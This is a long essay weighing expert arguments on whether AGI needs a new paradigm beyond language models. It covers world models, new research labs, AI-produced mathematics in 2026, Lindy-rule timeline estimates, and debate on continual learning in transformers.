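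A simple idea can still be hard to find. Natural selection takes a few sentences to explain, but people bred animals for thousands of years before anyone described it. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen could both be right that something deep is missing and still disagree about whether the field needs one more discovery or many.

### World models, symbols and generalisation

Yann LeCun objects to what language models learn to predict. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) covers a lecture he gave in Paris on 16 September, where he repeated that they are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the flutter of each leaf on a tree, which is both unpredictable and useless. A JEPA compresses what it sees into a more abstract description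 and predicts only that. If x is the present scene, a an action and y the scene that follows, training adjusts an encoder E and a predictor P to shrink the distance between

P(E(x), a) and E(y).

If the encoder turned every scene into the same value, this distance would be zero but the model would be useless, so designers have to add something to prevent that. A system with a good model of this kind could simulate actions and pick one whose predicted result is close to its goal.

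*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, distinguishes two bets in LeCun's programme, one on world models, which learn by observation how things behave, and one on reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the consequences. Reinforcement learning alone does not seem to be enough. A learner driver in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving. Waymo's driving system, which is not a language model and does learn from experience, still sometimes drives in circles after more than 200 million miles and billions more in simulation.

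There is some evidence for the first bet. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a model from LeCun's former employer, Meta, moved unfamiliar objects on command. For now, planning with such models works only on fairly short, specific tasks. Benson-Tilsen warns in general against mistaking a small instance of an idea for the full version. A program that plays a game against a copy of itself uses self-play, but children's self-play is far richer. A robot that can predict where an object will go has a world model in the same limited sense, and LeCun hopes eventually for systems that can also plan abstract work.

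Language models may also have a world model already. Transformer points out that they have had to build complex internal representations to predict text as well as they do. In early 2025, Google DeepMind announced its own project on simulating the world, so if world models prove useful, the large laboratories may add them to their existing systems. That would count as an addition to the current paradigm as long as pretraining and tuning still supplied most of the ability.

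Gary Marcus wants hybrids, usually called neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a component that applies explicit rules to symbols. Demski, who does not side with Marcus on this question, gives a good example of what the rules are for. A transformer many times the size of the brain would still fail to match parentheses nested beyond some depth, while a person who knows the rule can keep going with effort. However, language models can already write and run a program that matches the parentheses. Whether that counts as a hybrid or as a language model using a tool is another instance of the classification problem, and Marcus's prediction looks much better if it counts as a hybrid.

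Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, cites a talk by Altman, the head of OpenAI, as evidence that insiders are starting to agree. Altman said he would bet that someone will find a new architecture as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs, an earlier kind of network for processing text. This is a weaker claim than the one in Marcus's title, because the quoted words do not say that AGI depends on such an architecture. A new architecture could also leave the paradigm as defined here intact if it learned in the same way as the old one, as the transformer largely did.

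Ilya Sutskever, who helped to start the era of scaling, thinks the field has to go back to research, but he is the least specific of the critics about what should change. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that in a November 2025 interview he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expects more data and computing power to keep bringing progress, but probably not another leap like those of the past decade. He has not published a solution to the basic fault he sees, which is that models generalise far worse than people. Most of the other critics are trying to explain this same weakness.

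Marcus's list of those who have lost faith in pure scaling is impressive and includes Sutskever and LeCun, but it would be stronger evidence if the people on it agreed on what to do next. Poor generalisation could come from one or many missing algorithms, the wrong training target or, as Demski suspects, models that are still too small and training that rewards the wrong habits.

### The companies trying something else

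Investors have put substantial money into the alternatives. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories, or "neolabs", founded within two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code. Not all of this money backs a new paradigm. The term "neolab" also covers Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion and offers a platform for customising and fine-tuning AI models.

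LeCun's own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is a clearer case. Fortune (2025) described its aim as systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions. It was then seeking €500 million. By March 2026, when it was less than three months old, it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). A co-founder has since said that AMI is still researching and building, and gave no product plans or dates, as Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* relays from TechCrunch. World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, is further along. Its model Marble creates three-dimensional environments that users can explore, with possible uses in games, visual effects and robotics. But a system that can generate a convincing room may still be unable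 to learn a job in it.

Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised far more. Singh gives a total of $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion in August. SSI has also gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). SSI published no research in its first two years. In August an investor, Gavin Baker, said SSI planned to release its first model that month. 机器之心 connected this with an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

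The Globes headline calls SSI's expected product a language model. If it is one, and most of its ability comes from pretraining, then even a great success for SSI would be evidence for the current paradigm. Sutskever would have been right that the field needed more research, but the sufficiency view could still be true.

The companies pursuing alternatives have little to show yet beyond Marble and the robot experiments that came before AMI. This is only weak evidence against AMI's idea, because a company less than a year old would probably have little to show even if its idea were correct. SSI has had more than two years, but it chose to work towards a single product without frequent releases, so its lack of public results is hard to interpret.

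### The mathematics of 2026

A language model that could only repeat what people have written should fail at open mathematical problems, which have no published answer. Until recently, it was reasonable to expect models to fail at them. Demski himself complained in 2025 that when he asked models for new theorems, they produced plausible proofs that tacitly assumed the conclusion.

Results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, show how quickly models have improved at mathematics. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a corrected version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the set saturated. Epoch scores models against known answers, so the result demonstrates great skill but does not show that a model can make discoveries.

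A contest called First Proof came closer to testing discovery. In February 2026, mathematicians gave entrants a week to solve ten research questions, chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

Then in May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in a forum thread on *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model gave no value for δ. Will Sawin, a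 mathematician at Princeton, then showed that 0.014 works. That is tiny, but any fixed positive value refutes the conjecture. Sawin's refinement also means that an outside expert has worked with the argument closely enough to improve it.

In the thread, a postdoctoral mathematician from another field said that the proof drew on results in the literature but changed them substantially, and that he would consider it novel and exciting if it came out as a paper. One informal opinion doesn't settle much, but a good deal of human mathematics also adapts existing results in this way.

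OpenAI followed with ten more proofs in the summer. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The success rate could be high or very low. OpenAI published a much larger set in October, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #190* as solutions to hundreds of problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, covers 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model.

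How far to trust these results depends on who or what has checked them. OpenAI supplied versions of the ten proofs, and of many of the 722, in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and anyone can rerun that check. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and Lean cannot assess whether a result is interesting. OpenAI has warned that the manuscripts without a formal version could contain errors, so the 722 remain claims until mathematicians have read those manuscripts.

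Even if many of the reported results are wrong, the rest are enough to refute the broad claim that language models can't produce anything new. There is similar evidence from computer security. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026, and that on two of the projects it studied, cURL and OpenSSL, the people who submitted the reports credited AI for most of the increase.

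### Solving a problem and inventing a concept

The narrower claim is that solving a problem differs from inventing concepts that people later use to think about problems. In the nineteenth century, Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois, working on the same subject, introduced the idea of a group, which mathematicians and physicists have since used for questions unrelated to such equations. On Benson-Tilsen's view, a machine that produced results like Abel's might only be searching known methods very efficiently, but regularly producing ideas like Galois's would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence.

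He did not make up this distinction to explain the results of 2026 away. He drew it in 2025, when a commenter raised AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic test keeps the good ones. It had found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Benson-Tilsen thought this said little about AGI, because such problems yield to a lot of routine algebraic searching, and he named the originating of mathematical concepts as the contrasting case. His prediction that models would produce few concepts that mathematicians find interesting also dates from that year. (Demski agreed with him about AlphaEvolve.)

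But the prediction is harder to falsify than it looks. He later said that solved Erdős problems had changed his mind very little, though he had not examined them. He also said that a flood of interesting concepts from language models would surprise and alarm him, but added that some such concepts might turn out to be easy to find, and that finding them might not be much of a step towards general intelligence. He may be right about that, but it means he could keep his view even if his prediction failed.

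In 2025, Demski guessed at a bolder version of Benson-Tilsen's view, in which the models of 2027 might have memorised nearly every research paper and still be unable to write a new one. Benson-Tilsen had not committed to that version, but anyone who held it should now give it up.

There is little direct evidence so far about new concepts either way. OpenAI kept the model's working notes for the ten proofs private and had a language model write an account of how each proof came together, so outsiders cannot look for new abstractions in the reasoning. They can see whether other mathematicians use ideas from the manuscripts elsewhere, but that may take years. Most papers by people introduce no lasting concept, so finding none in ten proofs would be almost no evidence, though finding none in several hundred correct and varied proofs would give some support to Benson-Tilsen.

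It also matters how much of AGI depends on this ability. Very few people ever invent a concept like the mathematical group, and a system that never did so could still perform nearly all the intellectual work people do. Benson-Tilsen would answer that Galois is only the most visible case of what every child does in forming the concept of a chair, and a new employee does in making sense of her workplace. If he is right, a system that can't invent mathematical concepts would also fail at much more ordinary learning. If a system can have one ability without the other, its success or failure at inventing mathematical concepts is weak evidence about AGI.

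### What the critics expect, and when

Benson-Tilsen gives less than a 4% chance that the large laboratories' current work will lead to AGI by 2030. Elsewhere he has put the chance of AGI within ten to fifteen years at 3–10%, with a median arrival date around 2075, and he admits these figures are close to guesses. He therefore fits the third possibility rather than the new-paradigm view.

LeCun is at least as dismissive of language models, but he allows that human-level AI could come within about a decade. Sutskever said in his 2025 interview that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps five to twenty years away. Byrnes's view implies that superintelligence would quickly follow the right discovery, but that discovery could come next year or in thirty years. Marcus's case against scaling does not include a date.

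In 2025, one critic went further than any of them, arguing that language models had gained no fundamentally new ability since GPT-3.5 and that everything after it was superficial. The mathematical results of 2026 make that claim hard to defend. He nevertheless thought AGI would probably arrive in the 2030s, through either a slight tweak to the architecture or something completely new. He based the date on a rough estimate of how many ideas were still missing and how big they were.

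## How soon a new paradigm could arrive and mature

In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but disputes the common conclusion that it must therefore be a long way off. He estimates the wait for the next big advance solely from the time since the last one.

### The Lindy estimate

His rule is Lindy's law, which takes its name from a New York delicatessen where comedians theorised about how long shows would run. If something has already lasted t years, then

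P(it lasts at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

The wait for an advance as big as the transformer began in 2017, so t is 9. The chance that this wait lasts at least three more years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years. The same arithmetic gives a 50% chance within 9 years and a 75% chance within 27. For an advance as big as deep learning, t is 16, and the chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75% after about 5, 16 and 48 years.

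Alexander stresses the short end of these ranges. Three to five years is about as long as people who expect AGI from language models think it will take. On this estimate, even someone who is sure those people are wrong should see a one-in-four chance that the missing advance arrives just as soon.

An advance is not yet AGI, however. The chance that something as big as the transformer arrives within ten years is 10/19, or 53%. The transformer itself needed five years to lead to ChatGPT. If its successor needs five years to become AGI, it has to arrive within the next five, and the chance of AGI within ten years falls to 5/14, or 36%. (All of this supposes that language models don't get there first.)

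### What the rule assumes

In an earlier essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends the rule by comparing two geysers. One last erupted 100,000 years ago, so a passer-by is extremely unlikely to have arrived within an hour of its next eruption. The other last erupted ten minutes ago, so an eruption within the hour is quite likely. He recommends the rule only when a forecaster knows nothing else about the process.

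*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) examines an earlier version of the formula by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit had an even chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life, so he gave even odds that it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit, within that range.

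Caves objects that a thing's age alone is not enough to predict how much longer it will last. Applied to a woman on her fiftieth birthday, the rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. A forecaster also needs a prior view of how long such things last. Learning that something has survived to age t rules out shorter lifetimes but doesn't change the relative odds of longer ones. If Q(T) is the prior chance of lasting at least T years, the chance of lasting at least s more years is Q(t + s)/Q(t).

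This equals t/(t + s) only if Q(T) is proportional to 1/T, meaning that waits of twice the length are half as common. We have no evidence from AI research that they are. If Q fell as 1/T², the chance of AGI within ten years, with the five-year lag, would be 59% rather than 36%. If it fell as 1/√T, the chance would be 20%. Alexander uses the same kind of distribution in his essay on sigmoids and admits that he doesn't know what it would mean for AI.

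Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* forecasts AGI by treating each period of research as a trial that might succeed. The forecaster has to choose when the trials began, what counts as a trial, how likely the first was to succeed, and how firmly to hold that initial guess as failures accumulate. The same method works for the next transformer-sized advance, with one trial a year since 2017. An initial chance of one half gives nearly the Lindy figures, with a 50% chance of the advance within ten years and, after allowing for the lag, a 33% chance of AGI. But one half is a very high chance for a single year, since Alexander's list of landmark discoveries has only two advances of this class, deep learning and the transformer, in the fifty years up to 2017. Starting from one in 25 instead, and changing nothing else, lowers the two figures to 23% and 13%.

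That may be too low. The gap before deep learning was 43 years and the gap before the transformer only seven, and Alexander prefers to give recent gaps more weight because the pace may have changed. Forecasters' estimates can differ by a factor of almost three depending on whether they use the long record or the recent one, even before they consider any specific proposal for a new paradigm.

### Which advance to count from

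The answer also depends on how big an advance AGI needs. The table applies the Lindy rule to four candidates. One is backpropagation, which became widely known around 1986 and is the method for working out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. Alexander left it off his list, but several of his readers thought it belonged there.

| AGI needs an advance as big as | Years ago | 25% chance of the advance within | AGI within ten years, no lag | AGI within ten years, five-year lag |
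|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer and language models (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 53% | 36% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 38% | 24% |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 40 | 13 years | 20% | 11% |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 14% | 8% |

Pretraining on a vast body of text arguably counts as a new paradigm in the sense used here, though the transformer by itself does not. Alexander gives both the same date, so the top row is defensible for someone like Yann LeCun, who wants to stay within deep learning but change what the network predicts. Steven Byrnes expects a learning algorithm much more like the brain's, so the better comparison for his view is probably deep learning or backpropagation, which lowers the chance to between 10% and 25%.

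One commenter checked the rule against the past. In 2007, forty years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have predicted another forty-year wait, but deep learning arrived three years later. In 2011, a year after deep learning, it would have predicted a one-year wait, but the transformer arrived six years later. The rule does worst just before and just after an advance, as in these examples, and should do better at moments picked at random. But the present isn't a random moment either, since people are asking about the next paradigm because the latest one has recently become impressive.

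The estimate also assumes that one advance is enough. If AGI needs two, the Lindy rule can't be used, because it implies that the second will come immediately after the first. If advances instead come at a steady average rate, with even odds of at least one in nine years, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 32%, close to the Lindy figure, and the chance of at least two is 6%. Someone who agrees with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that many ideas are missing can therefore accept all of Alexander's claims about the pace of discovery and still think AGI is very unlikely within ten years. The next big advance might also be one that AGI doesn't need.

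### More researchers and ready-made data centres

Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule implies. Later discoveries may be harder to make, but a growing field has more people looking for them. He thinks these two effects usually cancel out, so the time between advances stays about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any earlier science, and AI systems may soon do some of the searching themselves.

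His own essay gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while more computing keeps improving language models. If so, most of the new researchers are working on language models, and their number is a poor guide to how many people are looking for a replacement. One reader pointed out that a start-up would struggle to raise money by promising to match the language models of ten years ago after a decade of work and billions of dollars. Alexander answered that venture capitalists often fund strange ideas. The $23 billion that has gone to new research laboratories partly supports him, but some of it pays for work on language models.

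Alexander expects laboratories to search harder for a new approach if scaling stops working. He thinks they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would then resume where it left off. A few months would be enough only if one of those proposals were nearly right, and the laboratories would also need to keep their funding. One reader expects a stall to cause an economic crash and cut spending on AI by orders of magnitude. Alexander replied that scaling seemed to stall in 2024 without such a crash, and that people would still want more data centres for existing models, though he agreed that a stall of several years would do damage. The 2024 slowdown ended within months, when reasoning models arrived, so it is weak evidence of how investors would behave in a long one.

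The data centres themselves are a more certain advantage. They do little to speed up the discovery of a new idea, but they should shorten the time it takes to develop the idea once somebody has it.

### From invention to AGI

Alexander thinks that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up. That work is done, so a lab willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Byrnes adds that the field had to train many experts in machine learning and in running programs across many chips, who would still be available.

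However, the transformer took five years just to reach its first big commercial success. After nine years it has still not led to AGI, even with the fastest growth in computing and funding the field has ever had. If the lag from a new paradigm's arrival to AGI is L years, the Lindy chance of AGI within ten years is (10 − L)/(19 − L). A two-year lag gives 47%, a five-year lag gives 36%, and a nine-year lag gives 10%. Ready-made data centres are a reason to expect a lag of less than nine years, but not obviously less than five, because people would still have to find out how the new method behaves and invent its equivalents of chat training and reasoning.

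Some estimates of the lag are longer. One sceptic counts 41 years from backpropagation, which he dates to 1970, to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous. He also counts 73 years from the first mathematical model of neurons in 1943 to the defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He starts counting when somebody first had the idea, whereas Alexander's list mostly dates an advance from when it began to work well. Adding a forty-year lag to the wait until an advance works well would therefore count much of the same delay twice.

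Byrnes argues that the paradigm that replaces language models may be one of the many speculative approaches that few people have heard of because they don't yet do anything impressive, and that it may already be ten or more years old. In that case, part of the lag between conception and success has already passed.

### How suddenly a new paradigm would mature

Byrnes thinks nearly all of the lag will pass before anyone outside a small group notices. Once a new paradigm does something impressive that language models can't, he expects it to need perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, a system that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The AI 2027 scenario estimates that a similar advance would take millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the step from the first impressive result to superintelligence to take at most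 two years, and possibly no time at all, because a single training run might reach both in the same week.

Part of Byrnes's reason is that he expects the core of intelligence to be simple. The other part is that a brain-like system would learn differently from a language model. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful well before it understands much. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so it would look useless for most of its development. Because language models can already do a great deal, a brain-like system would be almost finished by the time it outdid them at anything important. Byrnes thinks it could then surpass human level with a little more work and more training time.

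Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated this with Byrnes, expects a slower transition, taking from six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. He argues that researchers would have a weaker version, with parts missing or running inefficiently, before the complete one, and that a simple idea can take a long time to get right. He says the core of today's language models would fit in a guide of about thirty pages, but getting from that core to the present systems took many years of research. Another commenter added that evolution improves things by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful alone. A third objected that people copying a finished design may not get working versions along the way. Someone rebuilding a dismantled modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in, even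 though engineers developed it gradually from cruder engines.

Greenblatt also expects developers to mix the new method with imitation of human data, or with language models themselves, to get useful results earlier. Byrnes doubts that the mixture would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. He thinks a module that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt replies that imitation does more than this in practice, since language models that train on random pieces of code get better at all kinds of other work. Greenblatt is more convincing here, because developers only need the mixture to perform better than the new method alone, and they would have a strong commercial reason to try it.

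Byrnes can't see what would make the transition take years. Something would have to let the new paradigm do impressive things while keeping it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency could do this, because an early version might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain to reach the same level, and improving the algorithm to match the brain's efficiency would take a while. Byrnes expects the existing 100,000 or so papers on how the brain works to supply the missing details quickly once someone understands the outline. Greenblatt considers that possible but unlikely.

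He supports his view with figures from Go. He estimates that a program like AlphaZero gains two to four standard deviations of human playing strength for every tenfold increase in computing. A skilled player is about two standard deviations above the median player, and strongly superhuman play is about 7.5 above it. By his estimate, going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. Around the level of the best human experts, he expects AI systems in practice to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate applied to the whole range, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

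How long a 300-fold increase in compute takes depends on the starting amount. Byrnes guesses that a new paradigm could train a human-level system from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. A 300-fold increase would then require a few hundred cards, which any large laboratory could provide immediately. Greenblatt expects the paradigm to become viable first on an enormous cluster, long before anyone can make it run on a small one. If the first human-level system already filled the world's largest cluster, and clusters kept growing 3.55-fold a year, a 30-fold increase would take almost three years and a 300-fold increase about four and a half, unless better algorithms reduced the need. This disagreement over starting size accounts for much of the difference between estimates of weeks and estimates of years.

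The Go figures support Byrnes if his guess about size is right, but nobody has a working brain-like algorithm to test that guess. New machine learning methods have usually started out inefficient and improved later, which is some reason to side with Greenblatt.

Byrnes's short final stage does not make AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, come sooner, because he places the slow part of the work before anyone is impressed by the results. In 2025 he estimated that superintelligence was probably 5 to 25 years away and said that he could not rule out earlier or later dates. His view does, however, imply less warning before AGI. If Greenblatt is right, a new paradigm that will produce AGI by 2036 should show useful results some time before then, probably in combination with language models. If Byrnes is right, the absence of such results in 2034 would be only weak evidence that AGI was not about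 to arrive.

### The case that a new paradigm is far off

One commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models fail. In this view, very short timelines became common only because language models succeeded. Without that success, forecasters would be left with neuroscience, an old field that has not found the brain's central algorithm and can't be sure there is one. People who still expect AGI in a decade or so after such a failure may be repeating a belief after abandoning their original reasons for it.

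The defender of shorter timelines replied that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for the relevant experiments. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations over a lifetime. A training run of that size cost around $200,000 at the time of the exchange, and the defender expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. If AGI becomes possible once many researchers can afford experiments on this scale, the next ten years are a likely time for it. The sceptic asked why one lifetime should be the right comparison, when evolution used far more computing to produce the brain. Both agreed to give some weight to each comparison. The defender then estimated around a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if progress on language models stalled, and the sceptic no longer disputed this.

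A more general argument for a long wait is that somebody should have found a far better paradigm already, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier, though he names a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize, though its proof may turn out to be elegant. The comparison suggests that a better paradigm could exist even though nobody has found it, but not that one will arrive soon, since the Riemann hypothesis has been open since 1859.

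The sceptic who counted the lags from 1943 and 1970 thinks that even if someone found the right idea soon, it would be extremely unlikely to become a working AGI within seven years. He also cites a survey in which neuroscientists guessed that an emulation of a mouse brain might come around 2065 and one of a human brain around 2125. But an emulation copies a particular brain in detail, and AGI may need only the general method by which brains learn, so these dates are weak evidence about how soon the approach Byrnes has in mind could work.

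Byrnes took "extremely unlikely" to mean less than 0.1% and called that far too confident, since language models went from nothing to GPT-4 in about five years. He said he would not have bothered to object to "less than 20%". The sceptic answered that the 0.1% referred to AGI arriving within seven years by any route, and that he had never put a number on the step from idea to finished system. He said that number would depend on what the right idea is, and that the date of AGI would also depend on whether someone has already had that idea, which he considers basically unknowable.

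## Whether language models can go on learning after training

If a language model could learn a new job as an employee does, AGI would not require a new paradigm. Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that a model can't do this while its weights stay fixed, however well it reasons and however much text it can read at once. Byrnes trained as a physicist and studies the algorithms of the brain as a research fellow at Astera. The comments below his argument include some of the best replies.

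By continual learning, Byrnes means more than a good memory. His standard examples are the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that taught itself Atari games, and AlphaZero. A deep Q network estimates Q(s, a), the future score it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each move, it compares this estimate with

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the points r it has just won plus its own best estimate for the next situation, s′, scaled down slightly by γ because later points count for less. It then changes its weights to shrink the difference. Each correction builds on estimates that earlier corrections have improved, so the program can go from random play to expert play without ever seeing an expert.

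Byrnes thinks people learn in broadly this way. He argues that no set of notes given to a 15-year-old could replace the twenty years it takes her to become a world expert in her field. He also thinks that a group of human geniuses sealed in a virtual world for a hundred years would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, and he doubts that a group of language models with fixed weights would.

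### Imitating a learner

Suppose a developer trains a transformer to predict the moves of a deep Q network while that network learns the game Breakout over a million steps. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and has it play the moves it predicts. The transformer may well play as the Q network did at some stage of its training. Byrnes asks whether the transformer would keep improving for another ten million moves, until it played better than anything it had seen, as the Q network might.

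Byrnes thinks it would not. A predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the Q-learning program among them and run it. A real transformer can only learn the closest approximation that its fixed network can compute. To keep pace with the learner, it would have to reproduce in its temporary internal activity what the learner did by changing its weights millions of times. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of all those learning steps is to carry them out in a system whose weights do change. In the same way, a language model might imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, without being able to imitate how he learns during that month.

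Some researchers claim to have trained transformers that do reinforcement learning in context. Byrnes objects that they confuse learning a skill with learning how to learn. If he watches a friend take an hour to find a video-game boss's weak point, he can then beat the boss in five minutes, but he has only learned how to beat that boss. The commenter glazgogabgolab cited a graph from an experiment in which a transformer trained to imitate a teacher seemed to outdo it, but later agreed that the graph did not show this. The imitator had probably seen the teacher improve beyond the point where the graph stopped. Byrnes proposes ending the recordings of the teacher while it is still improving, then testing whether the imitator gets past the best play it saw.

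In a similar experiment on a tiny scale, another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 pulls, and the network kept learning through the hundredth pull. So a network with fixed weights can copy a learning rule, at least when the rule only has to track how often each machine has been tried and how well it has paid. A deep Q network has to track all its weights, and Byrnes's doubt is about learners of that size or larger.

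A third commenter worried that, ten years ago, the same argument might have seemed to show that no transformer could do eight hours of a programmer's work, since a programmer has to learn her way around an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that this counts as learning only for a human. He argued that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a hundred years of reading day and night, could do METR's eight-hour tasks by recombining what they already knew. That is possible, but then longer time horizons would not change Byrnes's mind, so his view has to be tested some other way.

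### The linear-algebra test

Byrnes offers a thought experiment in which a new model is trained on data that excludes linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices and vectors) and everything that depends on it. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text that it can read at once, and asked hard questions that the books do not directly answer. He predicts that the model would fail, however much reasoning it wrote out first.

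Byrnes's reason is that the concepts of an unfamiliar field are explained in terms of one another. A textbook sentence about row operations and elementary matrices would connect one meaningless term to another for the model, as it would for a student on her first day. After some weeks of study, the student's brain has changed and the sentence begins to make sense. Her notes are useful to her only because of that change. If she had them before the course, she would still need those weeks to learn the material. Byrnes thinks the model would fail just as badly with the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed matrices in the nineteenth century.

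Nobody has run the experiment. It would be expensive, and the result might be hard to interpret. Physics, statistics and computing use so much linear algebra that a model trained without it would probably be weaker at everything. Byrnes therefore relies on indirect evidence. He notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing very original work also report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas, and models fail more often in private codebases whose many connected parts resemble nothing on the internet.

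All this fits Byrnes's theory, but it also fits a milder one, that models can learn new concepts from context but only slowly and unreliably. If the milder theory is right, better training might fix the problem. To rule it out, Byrnes needs to explain why a model with more time and more writing could not learn what a student learns in a few weeks.

### Why each token starts from the first layer

His reason is based on the design of the transformer, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network combines what the lower layers have computed about that token with what they have computed about earlier ones. Information never moves back down the stack, so layer 4 cannot use what layer 7 computed about an earlier token.

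The longest chain of dependent steps in a transformer is therefore about as long as its stack of layers is high. *Opaque serial depth* reports that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls transformers "wide but shallow" because they do a great deal of work in parallel but only a few steps in sequence.

To understand eigenvectors, a student must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, what a matrix is. A model that learned about matrices in training can start from the concept in its weights, but a model that has only the textbook must reconstruct the idea of a matrix in its lower layers, then multiplication in the layers above, and so on. If it runs out of layers before it gets to eigenvectors, it will choose the next token without having understood them. That token is then added to the text, and the model must start again from the first layer. Byrnes thinks the same limit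 applies when the model writes out its own reasoning, because this only gives it more text to process in the same way.

One reply is that a language model can pass information from its top layer back to its first by writing a token, which the first layer reads on the next pass. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues) describes chain of thought as a way to do more sequential computation, and credits it with getting language models past a plateau in hard mathematics. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can carry out a chain of up to roughly L × T steps.

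But the token that each pass adds for the next carries little information. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most 17 bits, while the network's internal representation of the same token consists of thousands of numbers. The model also stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, but its lower layers can use only the lower-layer results, which contain little of what it has worked out. Chain of thought certainly gives the model more steps, but Byrnes and his critics disagree about whether it can carry a new concept forward or only a description that the model must decipher each time.

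### The replies

The commenter who pressed this point hardest, whom another participant calls Alex, agrees that current models would fail the linear-algebra test and claims only that continued scaling might plausibly produce models that pass it. A model that has grasped what a matrix is could write a short explanation in words that its own early layers process easily. When processing later tokens, it could then use the explanation almost as if the idea were in its weights. At this point in the discussion, Alex conceded that current models are bad at this and that automating AI research might first require algorithms designed for continual learning.

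Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain such explanations. Alex replied that textbook authors write for people, while reinforcement learning could train a model to write for itself. It might learn to find analogies that suit it, to write several explanations of the same idea, and to notice when one fails and try another. This would be messy and very inefficient, but so was the development of linear algebra, which took many people a long time.

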